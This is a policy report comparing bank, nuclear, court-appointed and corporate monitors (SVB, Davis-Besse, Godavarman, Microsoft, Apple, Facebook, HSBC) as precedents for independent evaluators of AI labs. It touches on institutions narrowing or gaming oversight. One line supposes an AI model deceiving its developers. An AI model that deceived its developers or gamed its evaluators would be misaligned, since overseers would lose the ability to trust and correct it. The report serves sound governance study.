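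SVB's examiners were also slow to act. In autumn 2021 the team considered rating governance "Deficient-1", but decided it lacked support because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier. It made the downgrade the following August. On 1 December 2022 the team warned senior officials that liquidity was SVB's greatest exposure in a recession, but it was still drafting the memorandum of understanding in March 2023.

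According to the 2023 review, supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus while the bank's condition worsened. The San Francisco Reserve Bank had formal authority to set ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from Board staff, who also graded its work. In 2022 those staff rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong". Their reviews did not help much because they had taken part in the decisions they were reviewing.

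The Federal Reserve has since commissioned another account. Its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* described the earlier review as an internal exercise with a short timetable and limited scope. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Board, presented the first findings of the consulting firm Starling in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reported Starling's findings that supervisors knew or should have known about the vulnerabilities by March 2022, and that examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) noted that these findings were an assessment of three earlier government reviews. A second interim review, which Bowman described in November, found that staff had taken substantial action but had not resolved the problems.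 *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that this review blamed divided authority between the Board and the Reserve Banks.

Both accounts agree that supervisors had much of the information they needed, but they disagree about the role of politics. The 2023 review partly blamed looser rules that followed a 2018 law, and a shift in policy that made staff feel they needed more proof before acting. Starling concluded that the law's requirement to adapt regulation to each bank's size had not caused the delays. Even if that is right, it does not address the effect of the looser rules. The 2023 review calculated that under the earlier rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and would have had to respond.

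Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because the Federal Reserve did not release Starling's September report. Starling said it could not share the document without its client's permission, a tighter restriction than METR faces at Anthropic. In June, before the findings appeared, senators had alleged that Starling had a significant conflict of interest, in a letter to Bowman published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren later called the report an attempt to rewrite history to justify deregulation. Those who review a supervisor can face the same doubts about their independence as an AI lab's evaluator.

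### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Beim's 2009 report drew on interviews with staff and described a culture of deference. Supervisors often trusted banks to understand their own risks, and some who worked inside a bank came to share its outlook. Staff were also afraid to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened criticism as it passed up the hierarchy.

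This was mostly a failure to escalate. Rotation can limit friendships with bankers, but it doesn't help examiners who are afraid of their own managers. The 2023 review of SVB found a similar preference for consensus at a different Reserve Bank and noted that many of the issues had come up in earlier reviews. Cultural explanations are hard to test, however. bankregblog wrote in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* that the review's most interesting conclusions were also "the most nebulous".

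### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel head that covers the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracks and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water.

Signs of the leak had been accumulating for years. Filters inside the reactor building kept clogging with rust and boric acid, and photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the reactor head. NRC inspectors had the necessary access and knew about some of these signs, but did not realise what they meant together.

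In 2001, after other plants had found similar cracks, NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection by the end of the year. They never issued it, and let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to the owner had strongly influenced the decision, but the commission's chairman disputed this finding.

Nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity when staff made that compromise, and the owner had given the agency false information about its earlier inspections. The plant stayed shut for two years, and in 2006 the owner agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The penalty came too late to prevent the corrosion, but it gave other owners a reason to tell inspectors the truth.

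### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the Federal Reserve has been shrinking and narrowing its supervision. Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) reported that Bowman planned to cut the Board's supervision division from nearly 500 positions to about 350 by the end of 2026. Rugaber and Sweet (2025) reported that Michael Barr, who held Bowman's job when SVB failed, objected that the cuts would slow supervisors down and limit findings and enforcement.

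New operating principles, which the Federal Reserve (2025) released in November of that year, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, tightened the requirements in April:

- To issue a formal finding about a threat to a bank's safety, supervisors must show a significant probability of significant financial harm, unless such harm has already happened.
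- To take enforcement action over an unsafe practice, they must show an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", or actual abnormal harm. "Abnormal" here means substantially higher than normal or significant.
- They should normally rely on a bank's own internal audit to confirm that it has fixed a problem, unless that audit is ineffective.
- If a bank finds a problem itself and promptly starts to fix it, supervisors should normally make a nonbinding observation instead of a formal finding.
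- Comparative reviews of several large banks need special approval.

In *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine judged that the principles favour the banks on balance.

The argument for a narrower focus is reasonable. In a 2026 speech published by the BIS, an organisation of central banks, an American supervisor cited SVB as proof that more findings do not make better supervision. SVB partly fits that argument, since 15 of its 31 open findings concerned technology, data and vendors. Its large unrealised losses might also have met the new standard for a finding, because under the principles a bank is significantly harmed if losses at current market prices would leave it less than well capitalised.

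The higher burden of proof is harder to defend. The 2023 review found that supervisors acted late partly because they felt they needed more evidence, and the new principles make a demanding standard official. Supervisors will struggle to meet it when they warn about unfamiliar risks, because they have little past experience from which to estimate a probability.

Other changes respond more directly to what went wrong. Findings must now state in plain language what a bank needs to fix. Examination teams must send their leaders a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act, which should make concerns less likely to stall. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve would also reorganise supervision into five regions under one leader and raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. A single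 leader could reduce the confusion over authority, but higher thresholds could repeat part of the SVB problem, since that bank came under closer supervision only after it had grown very large.

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* describes a proposal to make the ratings focus more on material financial risk. Congress has also reduced how often smaller banks are examined. In September the agencies raised the asset limit for an 18-month examination cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion.

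Nuclear oversight is under similar pressure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months and to revise its reactor inspection system to reduce unnecessary burdens. The next month he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners. A legal mandate protects inspectors from the companies they inspect, but not from a government that wants lighter inspection.

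### What the AI arrangements share and lack

AI evaluators are most like bank examiners in where they work and what they can see, at least at Anthropic. The biggest difference is what happens after they find a problem.

| Feature | Bank examiners | Nuclear inspectors | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing presence | Yes, at large banks | Yes, at each site | METR at Anthropic; short pilots at OpenAI |
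| Broad access to staff and records | Yes, by law | Yes, by law | Near parity with risk staff for METR at Anthropic; limited at OpenAI; by agreement at both |
| Independent appointment | Yes, by the agency | Yes, by the agency | No, the company chooses |
| Grades with known consequences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power to order changes | Yes, through the agency | Yes, through the agency | No |
| Limits on time with one firm | Five years for lead examiners at large national banks | Seven years | No common rule |
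| Published findings | Few, mainly formal orders | Most | Yes, with redactions |

AI evaluators do better than bank examiners at publishing their findings, and the comparison with banks could mislead if labs used it to justify more secrecy. A bad report can destroy a bank within days because depositors rush to withdraw their money, but an AI lab has no depositors. Nuclear plants are a better model because the NRC protects security information but still publishes most findings and their grades. If METR found a serious weakness at Anthropic and the company did nothing for seven months, METR could at least tell the public, which SVB's examiners could not do.

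## How courts supervise an institution for years

Courts usually close a case once they have decided it. But when a prison, police force or ministry has been breaking the law for years, a single order often changes little, so judges in the United States, India and Colombia have kept some cases open for decades and appointed outsiders to check on progress. Like METR at Anthropic, these outsiders mostly investigate and recommend, but a judge can turn their recommendations into binding orders and punish officials who disobey.

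### From a judgment to contempt

American lawyers call an order that requires an institution to reform a structural injunction. A consent decree has the same force, but the two sides negotiate its terms and the judge then adopts them as an order. Supervision usually follows this sequence:

1. The judge finds a violation or approves a settlement, and retains jurisdiction, meaning continued authority over the case.
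2. The order sets targets, such as a maximum number of prisoners or a duty to record every use of force.
3. The judge appoints someone to check. This may be a special master (an expert who assists the judge), a monitor or a committee.
4. The institution and the appointed expert report to the judge at set intervals.
5. Both sides can object. In American federal courts, the judge must normally decide afresh any factual finding by a special master that a party disputes.
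6. The judge issues further orders as circumstances change.
7. If the institution disobeys, the judge can hold it or its officials in contempt. Civil contempt applies pressure, often through a fine that grows until they comply. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and can mean prison.

Contempt fines can push even a legislature to act. In December 2005 a federal judge gave Arizona until early in its next legislative session to properly fund lessons for pupils still learning English, or face fines starting at $500,000 a day. The fines began in late January 2006 and had exceeded $20 million when the legislature passed a new funding law in March. An appeals court later cancelled the fines, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court.

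### Vineet Narain and the continuing mandamus

A mandamus is a court order requiring a public authority to do its legal duty. India's Supreme Court turned it into a form of supervision in a corruption case. In 1991 the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) seized diaries that appeared to record large payments to senior politicians and officials, but did almost nothing with them. Petitioners went to the Court in October 1993.

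In *Vineet Narain & Others vs Union Of India & Another* (Verma, 1997), India's Supreme Court explained that simply ordering the agencies to do their job would be futile. They had shown no wish to investigate even after the case began, and some of the suspects held high office. The Court therefore kept the case pending, required the director of the Central Bureau of Investigation to supervise the work personally and report on progress, and barred the bureau from giving information to anyone with a personal interest in the outcome, including the head of the government. It called this procedure "continuing mandamus".

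The CBI eventually filed 34 sets of charges against 54 people, but trial judges dismissed many of the cases because the evidence did not justify a trial. Verma concluded that the investigation, the prosecution or both had been inadequate. The Court's supervision had got the CBI to act, but the Court was monitoring progress toward charges, which are a poor measure of an investigation's quality.

The Court had decided in advance that its supervision of each investigation would end once the CBI filed charges, and the ordinary courts would then take over. It also tried to make such supervision unnecessary in future by issuing rules to protect the CBI from political pressure, including a minimum two-year term for its director. The rules were to apply until Parliament passed its own law.

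### The forest case and its committee

T.N. Godavarman's case had no such end point. He petitioned the Supreme Court in 1995 about tree felling in the Nilgiri hills of southern India. In December 1996 the Court interpreted "forest" in the national conservation law to cover any land that fits the word's dictionary meaning, whoever owns it. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *T.N. Godavarman*, the Court thereby used a local complaint to govern forests across the country.

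The Supreme Court of India could not inspect the forests itself, so in 2002 it set up the Central Empowered Committee. According to the Court's *In Re: T.N. Godavarman Thirumulpad* (2024), the committee could demand documents from any person or government, inspect sites, hear complaints and suggest improvements. At first it could also summon witnesses and take evidence on oath, but the revised terms of 2007 mention only seeking a person's "assistance or presence".

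The committee needed the Court for almost any binding order. For example, the Court banned the felling of khair trees in the state of Himachal Pradesh in 1996. The committee could recommend relaxing the ban, but the Court had to permit felling, which it did under conditions in a 2018 judgment, as an order of the Supreme Court of India (2026) recounts. The Court also punished violations. In 2006 it jailed a former forest minister of Maharashtra and a senior official for a month because they had allowed wood-processing businesses to operate in defiance of its orders.

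In 2023 the committee ran into the limits of its mandate. The Court had allowed a convention centre at Patnitop, subject to the usual clearances, and less than three weeks later the committee submitted a report that in effect questioned the decision. The judges replied that a committee they had created could not act as a court of appeal over them. Its task was to check whether others obeyed the Court's orders, even orders its members thought unwise. After hearing that members sometimes disagreed, the judges also told the committee to submit any dissenting opinions with its reports. This lets the judges see when an expert recommendation is contested, which they might not notice on their own.

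### What changed in 2023

The government first established the committee under India's main environmental law in 2002, but the Court still regarded it as ad hoc. At the Court's suggestion, the government made it permanent in September 2023. The change gave the committee a firmer legal basis but also gave the government much more control over it.

| | Court's terms of 2002 and 2007 | Government notification of 2023 |
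|---|---|---|
| Members | Initially included two from non-governmental organisations | Chairman, three experts and a secretary, all chosen by the central government |
| Tenure | Under the 2002 order, only the Court could approve removals, except for the ministry's own nominee | Three years for the chairman and experts, renewable once, with an age limit of 66 |
| Reports of disobedience | To the Court and the central government | To the central government |
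| Disputed recommendations | The Court decides | The central government decides, subject to the Court's orders |

The environment ministry also pays the members, provides the staff and reviews the committee's work. In *Experts irked over revised structure of Central Empowered Committee* (Nitnaware, 2023), Claude Alvares, who directs the Goa Foundation, objected that officials appointed by the government might not question it. Ritwick Dutta, an environmental lawyer, would have dissolved the old committee, since India has had a specialised environmental court, the National Green Tribunal, since 2010. Dutta said the committee had always included retired forest officials and had never published its findings or had a website.

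In January 2024, the Supreme Court of India answered some of this by ruling that the government's decisions on the committee's advice remain subject to judicial orders and telling the committee to publish its procedures and meeting agendas. In practice, the committee still reports to the judges as well as to the government. When *In Re: T.N. Godavarman Thirumulpad* came up for hearing in November 2025, the list of business included the committee's report number 50 of that year.

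At about that time, the government's Cabinet Secretariat suggested reconsidering the committee's role because the tribunal existed. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Bars Union From Disbanding CEC Formed For Forest Protection* (2025) reported that the Court prohibited any step to disband the committee without the Court's approval. According to a case summary, *Supreme Court: Union Government Cannot Disband The Central Empowered Committee*, the judges said they could not have made many of their environmental orders without the committee's independent fact-finding.

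The open court case, rather than a permanent legal basis, protected the committee from the government, which could appoint its members and consider abolishing it. An AI auditor set up by statute could face the same problem if a minister chose its members and received its reports.

The Court can also enforce its orders without jailing anyone. In May 2026 it ordered the removal of encroachments from the forests of the Agasthyamalai region in Tamil Nadu and gave the committee continuing monitoring duties. According to the November order in *A John Kennedy vs State Of Tamil Nadu* (2026), the Court also banned new non-forest projects there until the authorities complied. Like the Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo's growth, the ban penalizes the institution that has to act for as long as it delays.

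### Schools, prisons and police in the United States

American judges first supervised institutions on a large scale after *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which held segregated public schools unconstitutional. A second ruling, in 1955, left local federal judges to oversee desegregation. By the 1970s judges were supervising prisons and psychiatric hospitals too.

An expert's reports can lead to much stronger court orders, as they did in California's prisons. A special master began overseeing mental health care there in the mid-1990s. After years of slow improvement, the master reported in 2007 that care was deteriorating because of overcrowding. That finding became part of the evidence for an order to reduce the prison population from nearly double the buildings' design capacity to 137.5% of it. The US Supreme Court upheld the order in 2011. The state still struggled to hire enough staff,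 and in 2024 a judge held it in contempt and imposed $112 million in fines. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2025 but told the judge to recalculate the amount.

Police decrees rest on a 1994 law that lets the Justice Department sue a police department over a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. The monitor is normally a team of former police chiefs, lawyers and researchers. The team reviews new policies, samples reports on the use of force, watches body-camera recordings, and tells the judge how far the police department has complied with the decree. It can't discipline officers or run the police department.

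The city usually pays the monitor but cannot dismiss it without the judge's agreement. A monitor is therefore less likely to lose its job for criticizing the city than METR is to lose access to a lab for criticizing the lab. A police monitor may instead be biased against finding that the city has complied, because its fees stop once the city does. In 2021 the Justice Department responded to this concern by calling for caps on monitors' fees and a hearing after five years on whether a decree should end.

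Congress dealt with the same problem differently in prison cases. Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, the judiciary pays the special master. The prison and the prisoners each propose up to five candidates, each side may strike up to three of the other's, and the judge chooses from the rest. The judge must reconsider every six months whether the master is still needed. Several of these rules could transfer to AI auditing, where the lab alone now picks the evaluator.

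### When a court has to let go

American law has several tests for changing or ending an order, and they have generally made it easier for institutions to get out.

| Source of the rule | Where it applies | Test |
|---|---|---|
| *Board of Education of Oklahoma City v. Dowell* (1991) | School desegregation | The district has complied in good faith and removed the effects of past segregation as far as practicable |
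| *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992) | Changes to decrees in institutional reform cases | Facts or law have changed significantly, and the proposed revision suits the change |
| Prison Litigation Reform Act (1996) | Prison conditions | After two years, the order ends on request unless the judge finds in writing that it is still needed to correct a current violation |
| *Horne v. Flores* (2009) | Ending orders in institutional reform cases | The institution no longer violates federal law and has a lasting remedy in place |

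The 1979 decree in *Rufo* required single cells for prisoners in a new Boston jail. The number of prisoners then grew beyond what the jail was planned to hold, and the sheriff asked to put two men in some cells. The lower courts applied an older test that allowed changes only to prevent a "grievous wrong". The Supreme Court replaced it with a more flexible test, but the sheriff still had to prove that circumstances had changed.

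*Horne* was the Arizona case about pupils learning English. The Court held, five to four, that the lower courts had focused too much on whether the state had increased a particular kind of funding. They should have asked whether Arizona was still breaking the law, since it might have fixed the problem by other means, such as better teaching methods. The majority also worried that officials sometimes welcome a decree because it secures money for their department or binds their successors.

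That concern is reasonable, because voters who elect a new mayor expect the mayor to be able to change policy. But an order's detailed requirements often exist to stop a violation from coming back, and current compliance cannot show whether it will. *Brown Fades* (Reardon, Grewal and colleagues, 2012) followed more than 200 school districts released from court desegregation orders between 1991 and 2009. Segregation rose gradually after release, compared with districts still under orders. Judges did not choose the districts at random, so part of the difference may have other causes. Still, a judge who checked only in the first year might have missed the rise.

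### The federal withdrawal from police decrees

An order also depends on someone who wants to enforce it. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Justice Department began withdrawing from reform efforts at eight law enforcement agencies and retracting its findings that they had violated the Constitution. The department asked judges to dismiss the cases in Minneapolis and Louisville, where it had already negotiated decrees.

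The U.S. Department of Justice said the previous administration had wrongly treated statistical disparities as proof of intentional discrimination and had relied on incomplete data. Harmeet Dhillon, who leads its civil rights division, also objected to decrees in principle, saying they take control of policing from local communities and give it to "unelected and unaccountable bureaucrats" (Lexington Herald-Leader, *DOJ to Dismiss Reforms, Lawsuits Against Ky., Mpls. Police Agencies*, 2025). Kristen Clarke, Dhillon's predecessor, replied that the findings drew on body-camera footage and officers' own statements.

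The Justice Department could withdraw from the two decrees so quickly because no judge had yet approved them. To withdraw from decrees already in force, it would have to persuade a judge, and some communities might object, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Justice Dept. moves to cancel police reform settlements*. The department was reviewing more than a dozen such decrees.

*Louisville consent decree* (Louisville Public Media, 2025) reported that Mayor Craig Greenberg said the city's reforms would continue even though the decree was over. But a later mayor could now drop them without asking a federal judge. Minneapolis was better protected because it also had a separate, court-enforceable settlement with Minnesota's human rights agency, so the state could still go to court after the federal government lost interest. AI labs have made most of their commitments voluntarily, which puts them closer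 to Louisville's position than to that of a city under a decree.

### Whether police decrees work

Li Sian Goh, in *Going Local* (2020), compared changes in police killings at departments under federal intervention with changes elsewhere. Decrees with court-appointed monitors were associated with 29% fewer deaths, and other forms of intervention showed no comparable drop. This is some of the most relevant evidence on what courts add to outside scrutiny. But the Justice Department often intervenes after an unusually bad period, so deaths might have fallen anyway.

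In *Policing the Police* (2020), Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer found that homicides and total crime fell on average after investigations of police forces that were not preceded by a widely publicised killing. But they estimated almost 900 additional homicides and almost 34,000 additional serious crimes after five investigations that did follow such a killing, including those in Baltimore, Chicago and Ferguson. They thought the most likely explanation was that police had abruptly become less active. In Chicago, officers' recorded contacts with civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation was announced.

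The second study measures the effect of investigations, which come before any decree, although critics often cite it against decrees. Devi and Fryer also considered whether stricter decrees could explain the rise in crime, but found that this explanation did not fit the data. Five cases from a period of intense public anger are a weak basis for generalising, but they suggest that people under scrutiny may do less of their job, which an overseer who counts only misconduct could mistake for progress.

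### Public hearings in Colombia

In January 2004 Colombia's Constitutional Court combined the claims of 1,150 families displaced by the country's armed conflict. Its judgment, T-025, declared an "unconstitutional state of affairs", meaning that so many agencies were failing so many people that deciding individual claims would not solve the problem. The Court ordered the government to work out what its existing promises would cost and how it would pay for them, but left it to design most of the programmes.

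The Court then kept the case open. Over about six years it issued 84 further orders and held 14 public hearings, according to César Rodríguez-Garavito's *Beyond the Courtroom* (2011). Ministers had to explain their progress in front of judges, journalists and organisations of displaced people. A commission of Colombian civil society groups carried out its own surveys, so the government's figures could be challenged. When officials said they lacked data on results, the Court made them develop indicators.

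Rodríguez-Garavito compared the case on displaced people with a 1998 judgment by the same court on Colombia's overcrowded prisons. In the prison case, the court found a similar failure and ordered ambitious plans, but did little to follow them up. Prison conditions remained so poor that the court declared them unconstitutional again in 2013. For displaced people, government spending rose and access to health care and schooling improved, though housing and incomes lagged far behind.

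Two cases cannot prove that hearings made the difference, because displaced families also had support from the United Nations and well-organised Colombian groups, while prisoners have few political allies. But the comparison shows that a strong order can fail without follow-up. It also suggests that publicity helps because people who know the facts can contradict an official at a public hearing. Outsiders cannot do this when an AI lab redacts the evidence behind a report.

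### Objections to supervision by judges

Judges are trained in law and have no special knowledge of forests, prisons or policing. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued more generally that courts are good at deciding between two parties but badly suited to problems in which each decision changes many others. For example, if a judge orders more staff for one prison, another prison may lose staff.

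The usual reply is that judges can set the goal and leave the institution to choose the means, as the Colombian court largely did. Charles Sabel and William Simon argued in *Destabilization Rights* (2004) that many American courts had moved toward this approach. When technical detail is unavoidable, a judge can appoint experts. According to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Weekly Round-Up* (2025), India's Supreme Court adopted an expert committee's recommendations for the damaged Corbett tiger reserve and ordered the state to start demolishing illegal buildings within three months and report on compliance within a year. The judges then depend on the experts, much as the public depends on METR, but in an open case the parties can usually see and challenge an expert's report before a judge bases an order on it.

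The second complaint, that supervision has no natural end, is harder to answer. By April 2026 the Godavarman case had more than 800 pending applications, many of them almost 25 years old, and Godavarman himself had been dead for about a decade. The Supreme Court of India gave lawyers until 31 May to justify each application in an online form or have it dismissed. The Court could not simply close the case. Before deciding on a proposal for night safaris, for example, it would have to settle the boundaries of a mountain range and of a tiger reserve's buffer zone. In May 2025, in *Bindu Kapurea versus Subhasish Panda*, the Court was still dealing with alleged contempt of an order from 1996.

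India's Supreme Court has started to close some cases. In March 2026, it ended a 42-year-old case about pollution around the Taj Mahal, *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India and Others* (Kant, 2026), which had accumulated more than 150 applications. Existing orders stay in force, but the remaining disputes moved to four new, narrower cases. The Supreme Court Observer pointed out that these could also attract applications and together recreate the old case. It is easier to set an end point at the start, as the Court did in *Vineet Narain*, or at least a date on which the institution can ask for release.

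Supervisors may also make policy without authorisation, which was Dhillon's complaint about monitors. Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod argued in *Democracy by Decree* (2003) that lawyers, experts and officials negotiate such decrees among themselves and end up running public services out of voters' reach. A monitor who only checks specific terms of a decree can answer this objection well, because the city agreed to those terms or a judge found them legally necessary, and the monitor cannot change them.

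The answer works less well for the Godavarman case, in which the Court turned one complaint into national policy. Its judges now accept that bringing local forest disputes to the country's highest court has made justice harder to reach. The Agasthyamalai orders show what can go wrong. The Court called for an eviction plan in May 2026, and forest dwellers then raised their rights under a 2006 law. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *Ex-CJI Gavai to head panel vetting forest rights claims in Tamil Nadu* (2026), the Court criticised the state for never starting to decide such claims and appointed another committee, led by a former chief justice, to scrutinise the results.

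Committees can multiply until it is unclear which of them is responsible. In *T.N. Godavarman Thirumulpad v. Union of India and Others* (2025), the Supreme Court of India put a single board in charge of the Delhi Ridge, a forested area in the capital, and abolished every other committee that courts, a tribunal or governments had appointed for it. A clear mandate therefore has to state both what an overseer may examine and how its job relates to everyone else's.

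Finally, an institution can learn to meet the paperwork requirements without changing how it behaves. Monitors can count written policies and training sessions much more easily than they can measure changes in how officers treat people. In Oakland, California, the police department had been under court supervision for almost 20 years when a judge put it on a one-year path to release in 2022. Investigators then found that the department had mishandled misconduct cases against a sergeant who had hit a parked car and driven away, and had later fired a gun in a lift at police headquarters. Two decades of reports had not fixed how the department disciplined its officers, but because the case was still open, the judge was able to respond by extending the supervision.

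## Monitors placed inside companies by judgments and settlements

A private company usually gets a monitor because it has broken the law, or a prosecutor says it has, and it accepts outside checks to avoid something worse. The monitor cannot fine or prosecute anyone. It has influence because a court or prosecutor is withholding a penalty and can impose it if the company breaks the deal. No AI lab appears to have such a safety monitor yet, but California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and a judgment or settlement in that case could require one.

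### From the violation to the end of the term

American prosecutors often offer a company a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file criminal charges but promise to drop them after a few years if the company pays, cooperates and reforms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they hold off prosecuting without keeping a charge open in court. In civil cases, a judge can impose a monitor after a trial or approve one as part of a settlement.

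A monitorship under the Justice Department's Criminal Division usually goes like this:

1. **Agreement.** The two sides settle how long the monitor will stay, often three years, and what it will examine, such as the company's controls against bribery.
2. **Selection.** The company proposes three candidates and names its favourite. Prosecutors interview them, and senior officials must approve the choice. The company pays the monitor but cannot hire that person for at least three years afterwards.
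3. **Work plan.** The monitor writes a plan, and the company and prosecutors comment on it.
4. **Reports.** The monitor reads documents, interviews staff and tests controls, then sends its findings and recommendations to the company and the prosecutors, typically once a year.
5. **Disputes.** The company must adopt each recommendation or propose another way to reach the same goal. If they cannot agree, prosecutors decide whether the company has done enough.
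6. **End.** Prosecutors can release the company early, extend the term or declare a breach. In a deferred prosecution the company has normally admitted the facts already, so it would have little defence at a trial.

The company has more say in choosing its monitor than the Gujarat factories had in choosing their auditors under the new rules. But unlike an AI lab with its auditor, the company cannot dismiss the monitor over an unwelcome report.

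### How much force a monitor borrows

Suppose a company cares only about money. What it can expect to lose by breaking its promises is

d × a × P

A monitor raises d, the chance that someone discovers the breach. Here a is the chance that the authority then acts, and P is the penalty.

If a breach carries a $1 billion penalty and the authority acts on half the breaches it learns of, the company's expected penalty depends on how many breaches are discovered. Without a monitor, the authority learns of 10% of them, and the expected penalty is $50 million per breach. A monitor that raises discovery to 60% increases it to $300 million. But if the authority loses interest and acts on only 5% of the breaches it learns of, the expected penalty falls to $30 million, even though the monitor works as well as before. That is less than the $50 million the company faced without a monitor, when the authority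 was more willing to act.

These numbers are invented, and companies also care about their reputations. Evidence from real monitorships is thin. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures of how well its agreements with companies worked. Individual monitorships are still useful to study because they failed and succeeded at different points in this chain.

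### Technical committees at Microsoft and Google

The closest precedent for putting engineers inside a software company came from the antitrust case against Microsoft. The 2002 final judgment required Microsoft to give competitors technical information so their programs could work with Windows. It also created a committee of three software experts. Microsoft chose one, the governments suing it chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft had to pay them, give them offices on its campus, show them its source code, and let them interview employees.

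The committee reported to the governments every six months and tried to settle competitors' complaints informally, but it could not issue orders. The judgment also barred its members from testifying and kept their findings out of any enforcement proceeding, so the governments would have had to prove a violation with other evidence. This made the committee less useful in court but gave Microsoft's engineers less reason to fear speaking openly.

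The committee's most useful work was testing whether someone could build working software from the documents that Microsoft supplied. Its engineers kept finding errors and gaps. The judgment was due to expire in November 2007, but because the documentation was still inadequate, Microsoft agreed to extend some of its terms. The judge later extended others, and the last ended in May 2011. The committee had little formal power, but Microsoft had to satisfy it to bring the judgment to an end.

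Google will face similar oversight. A federal court found in 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Judge Amit Mehta rejected a break-up in September 2025, and in December he detailed a six-year judgment that includes a technical committee to help implement and enforce it. The committee's members must have expertise in fields such as software engineering, AI and data security, and they can see source code under a confidentiality agreement. Google appealed the judgment in January 2026, and the government appealed the following month.

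The Google judgment also restricts exclusive deals for distributing the Gemini app, so one frontier AI lab is already subject to a court-ordered committee of technical experts. Because the committee deals with competition, such as whether rivals receive the right search data, it has no reason to examine whether Gemini might deceive its developers.

### Apple's fight with its monitor

Apple's e-books case shows how much a company can resist a monitor, even one imposed by a judge. In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. She appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, to review Apple's antitrust policies and training for two years.

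Apple objected almost immediately to Bromwich's fees and interview requests. He charged $1,100 an hour, and his first bill, for two weeks' work, came to more than $138,000. He also asked to interview senior executives and directors, which Apple considered far outside his task. Bromwich told the court that he had never received so little access in two decades of oversight work. Apple asked Cote to suspend the monitorship and then to remove him, and she refused.

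An appeals court let Bromwich continue in February 2014 but read his mandate narrowly. He could check whether Apple had suitable policies and taught them to its staff, but he could not look for new violations. In 2015 the court again refused to remove him, though it was uneasy that he had given a sworn statement supporting the government in the dispute. The Justice Department let the monitorship end on schedule that October, saying that Apple had improved its compliance programme despite its difficult relationship with Bromwich.

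Apple's complaint about cost was reasonable, since a monitor who bills by the hour profits from a wider investigation. But Apple had to persuade a judge to narrow the scope, and the judge could hear from Bromwich before deciding. METR had nobody to appeal to when Anthropic dropped part of its assessment.

### Facebook's assessor and HSBC's secret report

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, charged Facebook with deceiving users about their privacy, and Facebook settled in 2012. The order required an independent professional to assess Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do this.

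PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. For much of that period, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data from an app that had collected information on up to 87 million users, most of whom had never installed it. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015 and demanded that Cambridge Analytica delete the data, but did not disclose the transfer publicly until March 2018.

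The design of the assessments helps explain the failure. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, pointed out in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that the FTC required assessments rather than true audits. An assessor could accept a company's description of its own controls and then test whether they operated as described. If none of those controls covered a particular danger, the assessor might never examine that danger. Facebook had to send the FTC the first assessment automatically, but later ones only on request.

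The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and rewrote the terms of its privacy assessments. The assessor must now do its own fact-finding and testing, cannot rely mainly on management's statements, and reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors. In 2023 the FTC said that an assessor working under the new order had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and the agency used those findings to propose tighter restrictions. The company disputed the FTC's case, but the stricter terms seem to have produced a more critical assessment. This matters for AI because many current audits check a lab against commitments it wrote for itself.

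HSBC's monitor was more critical from the start, but the public could not read his findings. The bank had let Mexican and Colombian drug cartels launder money and had broken American sanctions. In December 2012 it agreed to pay $1.9 billion and accept a monitor under a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. The monitor, Michael Cherkasky, produced a report of about 1,000 pages in early 2015. According to the Justice Department's summary, he found that reform was too slow and that some managers had resisted it.

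A customer in a mortgage dispute with HSBC asked for the monitor's report, and in 2016 Judge John Gleeson ordered its release with redactions. The bank and the Justice Department appealed, arguing among other things that criminals could use the report to find the bank's weaknesses. In 2017 an appeals court reversed the order. It held that a judge has no general power to supervise a deferred prosecution without signs of misconduct, so the report was not a court document that the public had a right to see. HSBC's agreement expired that December, and the government dropped the charges.

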